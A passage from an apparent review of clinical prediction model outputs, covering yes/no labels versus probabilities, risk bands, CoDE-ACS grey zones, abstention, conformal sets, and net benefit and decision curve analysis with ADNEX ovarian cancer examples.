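A yes-or-no output is always coarse, because every patient above the cut-off gets the same result. Critics often treat coarseness and overconfidence as one fault, but the output is overconfident only if the software presents the result as near-certain or the clinician reads it that way.

### Coarse, overconfident or both

In transIOTA, 72% of the women whom ADNEX flagged at the 10% threshold had a malignant tumour, compared with 6% of those it did not flag. A printout reading "positive: 72 in 100 women with this result have cancer" would be calibrated for the flagged women. Reporting both results this way would in effect give a risk model with only two probabilities, 72% and 6%. A clinician who takes "positive" to mean "has cancer" and "negative" to mean "does not" replaces them with 100% and 0%.

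The Brier score separates the two faults:

| Probability the clinician works with | Brier score in transIOTA |
|---|---|
| 100% if flagged, 0% if not | 0.206 |
| 72% if flagged, 6% if not | 0.152 |
| Each woman's own probability, after recalibration | 0.118 |

Printing the predictive values improves the score by 0.054, and showing each woman's own probability improves it by another 0.034. About three-fifths of the loss in this dataset therefore comes from reading the result as certain, which printing two numbers would prevent. The figures in the lower two rows were fitted to the same women they were scored on, so both scores would probably be slightly worse in new patients.

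For rarer conditions the misreading can be much worse. In *Knowledge translation of prediction rules* (2021), Hemming and Taljaard discuss a score for people who come to an emergency department after fainting. About 36 of every 1,000 go on to have a serious adverse event. At one cut-off the score classifies 460 of the 1,000 as "at risk", and about 34 of those 460 (7%) have an event. The sensitivity is 93%. Hemming and Taljaard cite evidence that health professionals confuse sensitivity with the probability that the patient will have the event. Someone who did so here would tell an "at risk" patient that this probability is 93% instead of 7%. Hemming and Taljaard recommend giving the counts, such as 34 of 460, preferably with a diagram of 1,000 people.

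A printed predictive value also has to match the prevalence among local patients. At a prevalence of 5%, the ADNEX label should read between 12% and 24%. If a hospital left it at 72%, the output would be coarse and would also overstate the probability of disease.

### What the clinician can no longer do

Suppose two women have ADNEX probabilities of 11% and 85%. With a 10% threshold both are positive, and the risk that is correct for the positive group as a whole, 72%, is far from either woman's own. A woman at 9% is negative, although the woman at 11% is much closer in risk to her than to the woman at 85%. Wynants and colleagues consider such grouping especially undesirable when a model discriminates poorly, because the groups then overlap heavily. They give the example of couples who have trouble conceiving. Models are only moderately good at separating those who will conceive from those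 who will not, but a couple can still make good use of their own probability.

Applying a cut-off to an input can also separate similar patients and group different ones together. Emergency doctors often compare troponin with a fixed upper limit. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*, a review of AI for heart disease, points out that a value 1.5 times the limit makes a heart attack much more likely in a young man with sudden chest pain than in an older woman with kidney disease. Wynants and colleagues advise developers to keep inputs continuous and to form any groups from the model's output.

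The label also contains a judgement about how many unnecessary operations are acceptable for each necessary one, which the clinician cannot see. A threshold of 10% implies that one necessary operation is worth nine unnecessary ones, while a threshold of 41% implies that it is worth only 1.4. The clinician sees "positive" in either case, and it reads like a finding about the tumour.

A surgeon who disagrees with the ratio cannot apply another one. Among 1,000 women like those in the data of Wynants and colleagues, a 10% threshold flags about 575, of whom 69% have cancer. A surgeon whose own threshold is 41% would operate on all of them, because 69% is above 41%. But about 164 of these women have probabilities between 10% and 41%, and operating on them means 106 unnecessary operations for 57 necessary ones, more than this surgeon considers acceptable. A surgeon with a threshold of 6% would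 operate on none of the unflagged women, because only 3% of them have cancer, even though 57 of them have probabilities between 6% and 10%.

Later evidence causes a further difficulty. Suppose both women have a second test, and the result has a likelihood ratio of 0.2. This means that the result is a fifth as common in women with cancer as in women without it. A negative result on a test with a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 90% would have this ratio (0.18/0.90). To update a probability, the clinician converts it into odds, multiplies by the likelihood ratio and converts back:

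| What the clinician knows | Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 11% | 11% | 0.124 | 0.025 | 2.4% |
| Probability of 85% | 85% | 5.67 | 1.13 | 53% |
| Only "positive, predictive value 72%" | 72% | 2.57 | 0.51 | 34% |

Using the probabilities, the surgeon would now recommend conservative treatment for one woman and advanced surgery for the other. If the surgeon had only the label, they would assign both women a probability of 34%, and both would have advanced surgery.

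The 34% is correct for the group, since about 34 of every 100 flagged women with this second result have cancer. It is far off for both women, and the error comes from coarseness, not overconfidence. The calculation assumes that the second test is independent, meaning that among women with the same diagnosis its result is unrelated to the ADNEX probability. If an MRI scan mostly measured the same solid tissue as the ultrasound, it would repeat part of the evidence, and the update would have to be smaller.

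Finally, errors that develop over time are harder to notice from yes-or-no labels alone. If a laboratory changes its CA125 kit and readings double, many probabilities rise, but only women near the threshold move from negative to positive. A hospital that stores the probabilities can see the monthly average jump before any pathology results arrive, and can later compare expected with observed cancers. A hospital that stores only labels can track the share of women flagged and the predictive values, but these also change whenever the mix of patients does. The software can avoid this loss without displaying the probabilities, as long as it records them and someone checks the record.

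### When a yes or no is enough

Reducing a probability to yes or no loses information, because the user cannot recover the probability from the result. A user who has the probability and a threshold can still work out the yes or no, so an ideal decision-maker never does worse with the probability. But the probability helps only if it could change the decision. If a positive result always leads to one fixed action, the user agrees with the threshold, and nobody will learn anything more before acting, the user needs to know only which side of the threshold the patient is on.

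All three conditions must hold at once, and it is easy to overlook cases where one fails. Bowel screening in England invites everyone above the cut-off for further tests, so it seems to meet the conditions unless there is a queue for colonoscopy. If there is, someone has to decide who goes first, and a result of 500 micrograms is more urgent than one of 81. A family doctor may need only "refer", but the surgeon who receives the letter has a different decision to make, with a different threshold.

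Unlike the ideal user, real users have limited time and may forget the threshold or apply it inconsistently. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether they decide better with a probability than with a yes or no.

Emergencies, which Wynants and colleagues accept as an exception, are the best case for a yes-or-no output. A public defibrillator, for example, analyses the heart rhythm and advises whether to give a shock. A bystander has no threshold for deciding when to shock and cannot order another test, so "64% probability of a shockable rhythm" would not help them.

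Software that acts without a clinician has to convert its probability into an action, and there is no user who needs to see the number. The hospital still needs to know the threshold and keep the probabilities, or it cannot judge the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms or detect drift.

Trials in chest pain also support the use of simple cut-offs. Radcliffe Cardiology's *hs-cTn Risk Stratification Safely Cuts ED Stays for ACS* describes an analysis of 31,492 patients in HiSTORIC, a trial in which hospitals switched to a troponin rule-out pathway at different times. The pathway identified low-risk patients with a cut-off of 5 nanograms per litre, and it shortened stays and increased safe discharges. *The Limit of Detection in the Emergency Department Trial (LEGEND)* (2025) tested a strategy that combined troponin results with shared decision making. Among patients with 2 nanograms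 per litre or less, hospital stays were 3.6 hours shorter on average, with no difference in 30-day events, according to ReachMD's *LEGEND Trial Shortens Emergency Department Stay With Troponin Strategy* (2026). These trials show that a yes-or-no output can work well, but not that it works better than a probability, because neither compared the two. Shared decision making may also have contributed to the shorter stays in LEGEND.

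### Risk bands

Software can show more than two categories without showing a probability. The figures of Wynants and colleagues allow a calculation for three bands, again per 1,000 women:

| Predicted risk | Women | With a malignant tumour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 425 | 12 | 3% |
| 10% to 50% | 204 | 86 | 42% |
| 50% or more | 371 | 312 | 84% |

One extra cut-off splits the "positive" group, which averages 69%, into two bands averaging 42% and 84%. For the woman who was at 85% before the second test, a clinician who knew only her band would estimate 51% afterwards, close to the correct 53%. For the woman who was at 11%, the estimate would be 13% instead of 2.4%, and she would still have advanced surgery. Bands recover much of the information for patients near a band's average but little for those near its edge. They also need to be printed with their numbers, because "high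 risk" could mean 84% for an ovarian tumour and 20% after a fainting episode.

### A grey zone for suspected heart attacks

Three probability bands are particularly useful when each leads to a different action. The patient can go home if the probability is below a rule-out cut-off, treatment starts if it is above a rule-in cut-off, and the doctor orders another test if it falls in the grey zone between them. Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds divide decisions in the same way.

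CoDE-ACS (Collaboration for the Diagnosis and Evaluation of Acute Coronary Syndrome) gives a score from 0 to 100 that corresponds to the probability of a heart attack. Doudesis, Lee and colleagues developed it on 10,038 patients in Scotland (*Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations*, 2023). It combines the exact troponin level with 12 other inputs, including age, sex, hours since the symptoms began, kidney function and signs on the electrocardiogram. A score below 3 means low probability and a score of 61 or more means high probability.

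The researchers chose these cut-offs to meet preset predictive values, not by weighing harms and benefits. In the development data, 99.5% of patients in the low group with no sign of heart muscle injury on arrival turned out not to have a heart attack. Of patients in the high group who did have such signs, 80% had a heart attack.

They then tested the tool on 10,286 patients from seven other studies, 13% of whom had a heart attack. A single blood test put 61% in the low group, 10% in the high group and 29% in the grey zone. About 27 of the 1,299 patients with heart attacks were in the low group, which is 0.4% of that group. This miss rate is well within the 1–2% in the American emergency physicians' policy, but above the 0.1% that half of the surveyed clinicians demanded. In the high group, 76% had a heart attack, and by subtraction about 16% of the grey zone did. A yes-or-no version with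 a single cut-off at 3 would have merged the high group and the grey zone into one "positive" group, 32% of whom had a heart attack.

After a second troponin test, only 13% of patients remained in the grey zone. The software still shows their individual scores, which doctors can use to choose between admission and outpatient follow-up.

Hospitals can also move the cut-offs. With a rule-out score of 2 instead of 3, the low group shrinks from 61% to 50% of patients, and sensitivity rises from 97.9% to 98.8%. In the test data, this change would miss about 12 fewer heart attacks but send roughly 1,100 more patients for a second blood test, or almost 100 extra tests for each additional heart attack found. Whether that is worthwhile may depend on how cautious or overcrowded the hospital is. Doudesis and colleagues present this choice of cut-offs as an advantage over fixed troponin limits.

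Boeddinghaus, Doudesis and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for myocardial infarction compared to guideline recommended diagnostic pathways*, compared CoDE-ACS with pathways that use fixed troponin limits, in 4,105 patients at 12 sites. These are the results after a second blood test, taken at one hour for the first two pathways:

| Pathway | Low group | Without a heart attack in the low group | Grey zone | High group | With a heart attack in the high group |
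|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDE-ACS | 65% | 99.7% | 16% | 19% | 65% |
| European 0/1-hour pathway | 49% | 100% | 31% | 20% | 62% |
| High-STEACS (Scottish) | 71% | 99.7% | 0% | 29% | 48% |

The Scottish pathway has no intermediate group, so it classifies doubtful patients as either low or high risk. Many end up in the high-risk group, where fewer than half have a heart attack. The European pathway leaves almost a third of patients unclassified but misses almost no heart attacks. The review *Acute coronary syndromes* cites the European pathway's slightly higher negative predictive value as a reason to evaluate CoDE-ACS further before relying on it.

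These studies show how well CoDE-ACS sorts patients, but none used it to guide care. MDedge described a planned trial that would randomly assign patients to decisions based on CoDE-ACS or on troponin thresholds, with results expected the following year. The University of Edinburgh's *AI tool could improve heart attack diagnosis* announced that trials were under way in Scotland. No results seem to be out as of December 2026. *CoDE-ACS*, an undated page from the university's commercial arm, Edinburgh Innovations, describes work to turn the tool into a regulated medical device.

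The results of related approaches are a reason not to assume success. In a large South Australian trial reported by the European Society of Cardiology, another AI tool for suspected heart conditions influenced doctors' decisions but did not improve patients' outcomes. In August 2026 the PRESC1SE-MI trial, which covered 67,624 emergency visits according to the trade magazine CLP, compared a second troponin test after one hour with one after three hours. The faster pathway was as safe, but the European Society of Cardiology (2026) reports that patients did not leave any sooner. Classifying patients earlier is therefore not enough to shorten their stay in the emergency department.

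A grey zone also helps patients only if the extra test helps them. The TARGET-CTCA trial offered outpatient CT scans of the heart's arteries to people with intermediate troponin levels after doctors had ruled out a heart attack. The British Heart Foundation's *Study finds no benefit of heart CT scan* reports that the scans did not reduce heart attacks or cardiac deaths among the 3,170 participants over three years.

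### Software that declines to answer

Some software abstains in doubtful cases, giving no result and passing the case to a clinician. Suppose the clinician is a specialist who always makes the right diagnosis, and let r be the harm of the referral. Without a referral, acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected loss of p × B_TP. Under decision analysis, the software should abstain when r is smaller than both.

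With the ovarian figures (C_FP = 5 and B_TP = 80) and r = 2, the system should abstain when the probability is between 2.5% and 60%. These limits are the testing and test-treatment thresholds for a perfect test. The range would be narrower if the specialist could be wrong. If r were above 4.7, abstaining would never be worthwhile.

The formula covers patients whose probability is in the middle, but not those whose probability is unreliable, such as a child assessed by a model for adults or a woman with a blurred scan. Such a patient might still get a probability as low as 2%, and the system would abstain only if it separately checked the image quality or the type of patient. "No result" should come with a reason, because a borderline risk may call for another test and a blurred image for a new scan.

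Abstention also makes a model's published performance look better. Software that answers for 700 of 1,000 patients and is right about 665 of them has an accuracy of 95%, but it has left the 300 hardest cases to the clinician. Developers need to report both the accuracy and the share of patients who get an answer.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible diagnoses, with a mathematical guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. In the simplest version, the developer sets aside n patients with known diagnoses whom the model has not seen. For each patient, the developer computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a high value means the model was badly wrong. To get sets that contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time, the developer sorts these values from low to high and takes the value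 q in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. A new patient's set then contains every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 patients set aside, q is the 90th value. Suppose q is 0.80, so that a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 20% to be included in the set. Our patient, at 28% malignant and 72% benign, gets the set {benign, malignant}. The woman at 85% gets {malignant}, and the woman at 11% gets {benign}.

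The set is guaranteed to contain the true diagnosis with a probability of at least 90%, provided that the new patient and the held-out patients are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same population in no particular order. The guarantee does not require the model to be calibrated or even good, but a poor model produces larger and less useful sets.

The 90% is an average over all new patients and over all the groups of 99 that the developer might have set aside. With any one group of 99, the actual share could easily be 85% or 95%. If the hospital's patients change, the guarantee no longer applies.

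When sets of possible diagnoses contain the right one for 90% of patients overall, that guarantees much less for an individual patient than it seems to. If 40% of patients get a set with both diagnoses, those sets are always right, so all the errors fall on the other 60%, and a set with a single diagnosis is wrong for one patient in six. The errors can also fall mainly on the sick. Among 1,000 women of whom 100 have cancer, sets that contain the truth for 890 of the 900 healthy women and only 10 of the 100 with cancer are right 90% of the time.

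Developers can prevent this last problem by computing a separate q for each diagnosis, which guarantees 90% both among women with cancer and among women without it. They can do the same for age groups or hospitals if they have enough patients in each. But without further assumptions, a method can guarantee 90% for every possible combination of patient characteristics only by making the sets too large to be useful.

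A conformal set does not account for harms either. The woman at 11% gets {benign}, although her risk is above the 10% threshold for advanced surgery. A surgeon who treated the set as a recommendation would be using a cut-off of 20%, which comes from the model's past errors and a chosen error rate and does not reflect the consequences for her of surgery or a missed cancer. Sets are more useful when there are several possible diagnoses. With a limit of 10% across ADNEX's five tumour types, our patient's set would be {benign, borderline}, a short list of what to investigate next. The surgeon would still need the probabilities to decide whether to operate.

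## Net benefit and decision curves

Without a model, a hospital could give advanced surgery to every woman with an ovarian tumour or to none. ADNEX is worth using only if patients do better with it than under either policy. The AUROC and the Brier score cannot show whether they do, because neither depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary operation. A full decision analysis can, but it needs an estimate of the harm of every outcome, and such estimates are rare.

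Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a method that needs only the dataset on which researchers test the model. A decision threshold implies a ratio of harm to benefit, so the threshold can supply the weights. Reporting guidelines now mention the method, and its use has grown quickly. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, found 95 papers on it from 2017 in PubMed, and *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* reports more than 3,400 for 2022. Many people still find the method confusing. Vickers and colleagues have attended meetings where speakers showed a decision curve and then admitted they did not understand it.

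### From a threshold to net benefit

Compared with acting on no one, each true positive brings a benefit of B_TP and each false positive a harm of C_FP. With TP true positives and FP false positives among N patients, the average gain per patient is

(TP × B_TP − FP × C_FP) / N

Dividing by B_TP expresses this gain in true positives. The ratio C_FP/B_TP equals the odds of the threshold, t/(1 − t), which gives

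net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, the weight is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. Vickers and colleagues compare net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, with the threshold as the exchange rate. The highest possible net benefit is the prevalence, which a model reaches by finding every case with no false positives.

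For the 894 women in transIOTA, the results at the 10% threshold are:

| Who has advanced surgery | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| Women whom ADNEX flags | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |

Before rounding, the net benefit of ADNEX is 0.0144 higher than that of surgery for everyone. This is equivalent to finding 1.4 more cancers per 100 women without any additional false positives. No policy can find more cancers than surgery for everyone, so the gain is easier to understand as avoided operations. ADNEX spares 296 women with a benign tumour from advanced surgery and misses 20 cancers. If each missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the 20 missed cancers offset 180 of the avoided operations. The remaining 116 are equivalent to 13 fewer unnecessary operations per 100 women with no extra missed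 cancer.

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, distinguish between net benefit for the treated, which is the formula above, and net benefit for the untreated. The second counts in true negatives (TN) and subtracts false negatives (FN):

net benefit for the untreated = TN/N − (FN/N) × (1 − t)/t

For ADNEX this is 0.13, or the same 13 per 100. Vickers and colleagues recommend expressing the result as avoided interventions when the usual practice is to act on everyone.

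Where estimates of harm exist, net benefit agrees with the full calculation. With the harms that Wynants and colleagues assigned, 80 of every 1,000 women would die or become severely ill if surgeons used ADNEX at the 6% threshold, compared with 91 if every woman had advanced surgery. The difference in net benefit is 0.014 true positives per woman. Each true positive prevents 0.80 deaths or severe illnesses, so using ADNEX would prevent about 11 per 1,000 women.

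### Drawing and reading the curve

To draw a decision curve, researchers calculate net benefit at many thresholds and plot it on the vertical axis against the threshold on the horizontal axis. They add one line for acting on everyone and another for acting on no one. A change of threshold alters both the patients whom the model flags and the weight of a false positive. The sensitivities and specificities that Wynants and colleagues published, at a prevalence of 41%, give these points:

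| Threshold | ADNEX | Surgery for everyone | Surgery for no one | Unnecessary operations avoided per 100 women, compared with surgery for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0 | 23 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0 | 30 |
| 20% | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0 | 36 |
| 31% | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 39 |
| 41% | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0 | 43 |

The policy with the highest net benefit in a row is best for people who hold that row's threshold, and ADNEX has the highest in every row. The net benefit of operating on everyone equals the prevalence at a threshold of zero and falls to zero when the threshold reaches the prevalence. The alternative that the model has to outperform is therefore operating on everyone at thresholds below the prevalence and operating on no one at thresholds above it.

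If only 5% of women had cancer, surgery for everyone would have a net benefit of −0.056 at the 10% threshold, and ADNEX, with its sensitivity and specificity from transIOTA, would have 0.010. The relevant comparison would then be surgery for no one, which has a net benefit of zero, and the gain from using ADNEX would be equivalent to one more true positive per 100 women.

Vickers and colleagues suggest reading the horizontal axis as "preference" and the vertical axis as "benefit". Doctors towards the left worry mainly about missing the disease, and those towards the right about unnecessary procedures. Only thresholds that someone might reasonably hold matter. For ADNEX, these are the 5% to 40% that clinicians gave. In an invented study of biopsies for prostate cancer, Vickers and colleagues stop the curve at 20%, because they consider it unreasonable to require a higher risk before having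 a biopsy. Their model does better than biopsying every man, except at thresholds below 2–3%. Few people would choose a threshold that low for a painful procedure that can cause sepsis, but it would be plausible for a skin biopsy.

A favourable curve can therefore be of little use if the model's advantage lies at thresholds that doctors would not use. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) describes a model that looks for a heart valve with two flaps instead of three. Its net benefit is higher than that of acting on everyone only when the threshold is above about 23%. If a positive result led a specialist to look at the scan again, most doctors would probably act at a much lower risk, and the model would not help them.

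The curve cannot show which threshold to use. ADNEX has its highest net benefit in the 6% row, but only because false positives are weighted least there. The lead over the better default can't identify the right threshold either, because for a calibrated model it is always widest where the threshold equals the prevalence. Choosing the threshold with the widest lead would give 41% in these data, the same cut-off that the Youden index implies. Vickers and colleagues have seen researchers conclude that because a model was superior at thresholds between 30% and 40%, patients with a risk above 30–40% should choose treatment. They call this a fundamental misunderstanding, since the range of reasonable thresholds must first be set from the harms and benefits.

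### When a model beats each default

Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, shows that both comparisons come down to figures most clinicians know. If s is the share of patients whom the model flags and PPV is the positive predictive value, the formula for net benefit becomes

net benefit = s × (PPV − t) / (1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when PPV is greater than t. A model is therefore better than acting on no one if the share of flagged patients who have the condition exceeds the threshold. In transIOTA that share was 72%, far above the 10% threshold.

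For the comparison with acting on everyone, let m be the share of unflagged patients who have the condition, which is 1 minus the negative predictive value. The model's advantage is

(1 − s) × (t − m) / (1 − t)

The model is better only if m is below the threshold, because otherwise the patients it doesn't flag should have had the intervention. In transIOTA m was 6.3%, only 3.7 percentage points below the 10% threshold, so ADNEX is better. Only 35% of the women were unflagged, so the advantage in net benefit is 0.35 × 0.037 / 0.9, or 0.014.

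Anyone with the two predictive values at a threshold can make these checks without a decision curve. Hoessly also proposes plotting the positive predictive value against the threshold. This helps at high thresholds, where decision curves often shrink towards zero and become hard to tell apart, but the positive predictive value is still easy to compare with the threshold.

### How a model can be worse than no model

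A calibrated model passes both checks, apart from chance. Flagged patients have stated risks at or above the threshold, so their actual risks are on average at least that high. Unflagged patients have actual risks that are on average below it. Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2015) prove in *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models* that moderate calibration guarantees "non-harmful" decisions, meaning that the model's expected net benefit is no lower than that of either default. Without calibration there is no such guarantee, even if the model ranks patients well.

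Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated groups of 500,000 patients with known risks and then distorted the stated probabilities without changing the ranking. In one scenario, 20% of patients had the condition and the AUROC was 0.76. Their set-up allows an exact calculation of what happens when every log-odds is wrong by 1:

| Stated risks | Threshold | Net benefit if calibrated | Net benefit with the error | Better default |
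|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 10% | 0.126 | 0.103 | 0.111 (everyone) |
| Too high | 40% | 0.026 | −0.029 | 0 (no one) |

In the first row, some patients with a stated risk below 10% have an actual risk of up to 23%. About 11% of unflagged patients have the condition, so acting on everyone would be better. In the second row, a stated 40% corresponds to an actual 20%. Only 36% of the flagged patients have the condition, less than the 40% that would justify acting.

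Van Calster and Vickers found harm when a model underestimated risk at a threshold below the prevalence or overestimated it at a threshold above the prevalence. Overconfident models could do harm at thresholds on either side. Models whose probabilities were too close to the prevalence lost net benefit but never did worse than the defaults of treating everyone or treating no one. Calibration errors mattered less when discrimination was good or the threshold was close to the prevalence.

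Van Calster and Vickers also give real examples. The NICE version of the Framingham model, which overestimated cardiovascular risk in British patients, had a lower net benefit than treating nobody at thresholds of around 20% and above. Another model estimated the probability that lymph nodes contained only benign tissue after chemotherapy for testicular cancer, in which case surgery would be pointless. It was developed on data from 150 patients in Norway, and Van Calster and Vickers tested it on 315 in Indiana. The AUROC was still 0.77, but the calibration slope was only 0.53. Net benefit was lower than acting on everyone at thresholds up to 15%, and lower than acting on no one between 65% and 90%. After recalibration, it no longer fell below either alternative, although they recalibrated and tested the model on the same patients.

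ADNEX's calibration errors in transIOTA were almost as large as those in the first row of the table, with an intercept of 0.81. Van Calster and colleagues still found that it had a higher net benefit than both defaults at every threshold from 5% to 40%. Its high AUROC (0.91) probably limited the harm from miscalibration. Few women had risks near the threshold, so the errors changed few decisions that mattered. Recalibration raised net benefit at the 10% threshold only from 0.443 to 0.444.

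### Expected cost and the 6% cut-off

Expected cost, a measure from machine learning, adds up the harm of both kinds of error:

expected cost = (FN/N) × B_TP + (FP/N) × C_FP

The cost of a missed case is B_TP, the benefit of treatment that the patient forgoes. If a missed cancer counts nine times as much as an unnecessary operation, the costs are 9 and 1. At the 10% cut-off, ADNEX has an expected cost of (20 × 9 + 164)/894, or 0.385. But researchers who use this measure try every cut-off on the dataset and keep the one with the lowest expected cost. For ADNEX, that cut-off is 6%, with an expected cost of 0.355.

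The two methods differ because the stated risks were too low. With correct probabilities and a very large sample, the best cut-off would be 10%. In transIOTA, women with an actual risk of 10% had a stated risk below 5%, so the best cut-off was below 10%. It was 6% rather than lower probably because of chance in a sample of 894. After recalibration, the best cut-off was 15%. This flags the same women as 6% did before, because recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so the expected cost is still 0.355.

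Expected cost therefore does not reflect miscalibration. If a programmer divided every ADNEX probability by 100, the search would select a cut-off of 0.06% and the expected cost would not change. Net benefit at the 10% threshold, however, would fall to 0 because ADNEX would no longer flag anyone.

The right measure depends on how people will use the model. Net benefit describes the results for a surgeon who sees the probability and applies a threshold of 10%. A hospital that sets its own cut-off in the software, and has enough local outcome data to find a good one, can get closer to the lowest expected loss. It should check the cut-off on other patients, because the one that performs best in a single sample does so partly by chance.

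Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) worked out how the two approaches are related in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*. A cost curve plots the lowest expected cost against C_FP/(C_FP + B_TP), where C_FP is the harm of a false positive and B_TP is the benefit of a true positive. This ratio equals the decision threshold. A Brier curve has the same axes but uses the stated probabilities as they are, so the gap between the two curves is the loss from miscalibration. At any one threshold, the model that does better on the Brier curve also does better on the decision curve.

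Millard and colleagues suggest adding an "upper envelope" to decision curves, which shows the net benefit that the best cut-off would achieve at each threshold. For ADNEX at the 10% threshold, the envelope calculated from the lowest expected loss would be 0.446, compared with an actual net benefit of 0.443. So recalibration that preserves the ranking could gain at most about 0.3 true positives per 100 women in this dataset.

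### Averages over thresholds and standardised net benefit

The Brier score is the area under the Brier curve, so ADNEX's score of 0.133 is its average loss over all thresholds from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. Thresholds between 5% and 40% make up only 35% of that range, and most of the rest are higher thresholds that hardly anyone would use for ovarian cancer. A model with a better Brier score than another could therefore be the worse choice at a threshold of 10%.

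Averaging a decision curve over the reasonable range of thresholds is an imperfect remedy because net benefit sets the value of a true positive at 1 at every threshold, whereas the Brier curve keeps the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative constant. Millard and colleagues give the example of prostate biopsies, where younger men may have a lower threshold because they could gain more years of life. Finding a cancer in a younger man would then be worth more than finding one in an older man, but the average would count them equally. If one model is better for younger men and another for older men, choosing between them requires explicit weights for the two groups.

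Some researchers divide net benefit by the prevalence. This standardised net benefit has a maximum of 1 in every population, which makes validation studies easier to compare. In transIOTA it was 0.91 for ADNEX and 0.88 for operating on everyone. According to Van Calster and colleagues, decision scientists object that prevalence is an important part of a model's usefulness. A standardised net benefit of 0.9 is equivalent to 44 true positives per 100 women at the prevalence in transIOTA, but only 4.5 at a prevalence of 5%.

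### Whether to test for statistical significance

Another sample of women would give a somewhat different net benefit. For ADNEX at the 10% threshold, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.411 to 0.475, which includes the 0.428 for surgery for everyone. The interval for the difference between the two strategies is more informative, because a sample with more cancers increases both values. Calculated from the published counts, that interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.025, which corresponds to between 3 and 23 avoided operations per 100 women.

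Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*, argue that statistical significance should not decide whether doctors use a model. They imagine a statistician who can take either of two buses to catch a train. One has reached the station on time in 70% of trips and the other in 67%. The difference is not statistically significant, but the statistician has to choose one and should choose the first.

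Vickers and colleagues also show how many patients a study would need if statistical significance were required. In an invented study of 600 men, a well-calibrated model would spare 9 in 100 a biopsy at a threshold of 10%, but the p-value for the comparison with biopsying everyone is 0.058. A study with reasonable power would need four or five times as many men. At a threshold of 7.5% it would need about 12,000, and at 5% even 250,000 would be too few. They would use the uncertainty to decide whether further research is worthwhile, for example by estimating the probability that using the model is the best policy.

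Other statisticians give uncertainty a larger role. In a 2019 editorial that the 2023 paper discusses, Kerr, Marsh and Janes argued that policy makers need some measure of it, especially when the current policy is to treat no one. Hoessly also advises showing it. The bus example fits a surgeon who must decide tomorrow using a model that is already available. It fits a health ministry less well, because the ministry can wait for more data and may find it hard to withdraw software it has bought for every hospital. Publishing the interval for the difference helps both, as long as nobody treats an interval that includes zero as proof that the model is useless.

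### Testing costs, small differences and limited capacity

The standard formula leaves out the burden of using the model. Vickers and colleagues describe a correction in their 2019 guide. Clinicians say how many patients they would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect, and researchers subtract 1 divided by that number from the net benefit. If the answer for ADNEX were 200, the deduction would be 0.005, and the gain over surgery for everyone would fall from 0.014 to 0.009. If the answer were 69, the gain would disappear. The deduction is probably small for an ultrasound scan that most of these women have anyway, but it could be decisive for a model that required a biopsy.

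Differences in net benefit are often small and hard to judge. In *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026), which compares models that predict events over time, the best net benefit in the Framingham dataset was about 0.020, equivalent to finding 20 patients per 1,000 without treating anyone unnecessarily. In decision theory, any gain is worth having if the calculation already includes every downside, so the question is whether finding 20 patients per 1,000 justifies the effort of running the model.

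Two policies with the same net benefit can also lead to very different workloads. Recalibrating ADNEX left its net benefit at the 10% threshold almost unchanged, but the recalibrated model flagged 118 more women. A hospital manager would want to know about the extra operations, so researchers should publish the numbers of true and false positives next to the curve.

A hospital may be unable to operate on everyone whom the model flags. Suppose that 1,000 women like those in the data of Wynants and colleagues need a decision, that everyone accepts a threshold of 10%, and that there are places for only about 450 advanced operations. ADNEX flags 575 women. The weight of a false positive stays at 1/9, because the shortage does not change the harm of an unnecessary operation, but the results depend on who gets the places:

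| Who has advanced surgery | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| All 575 flagged women, if there were enough places | 0.38 |
| The 450 with the highest probabilities | 0.35 |
| 450 of the flagged women, in order of arrival | 0.30 |
| 450 of all the women, in order of arrival | 0.15 |

An ordinary decision curve shows only the net benefit of 0.38, which this hospital cannot reach. But the shortage makes the model more valuable compared with having no model, because its lead over the default grows from 0.03 to 0.20. The shortage also makes the probabilities more valuable, because with only a yes-or-no output, surgeons could not pick out the women at highest risk and would lose the equivalent of more than 5 true positives per 100 women.

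### Different patients and real outcomes

Calculating net benefit at 10% treats everyone as having a threshold of 10%, although patients' thresholds differ. Vickers and colleagues respond that if a model is best across the whole range of reasonable thresholds, doctors can use it without knowing each patient's threshold. If it is best in only part of that range, they would call its benefit unproven or restrict its use to settings where patients' thresholds fall in that part.

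This reply assumes that the model works equally well for patients with different preferences. For instance, younger women might have both a lower threshold and a lower risk, but the net benefit at 5% is calculated from women of all ages. If the dataset is large enough, separate decision curves for younger and older women would show whether this matters.

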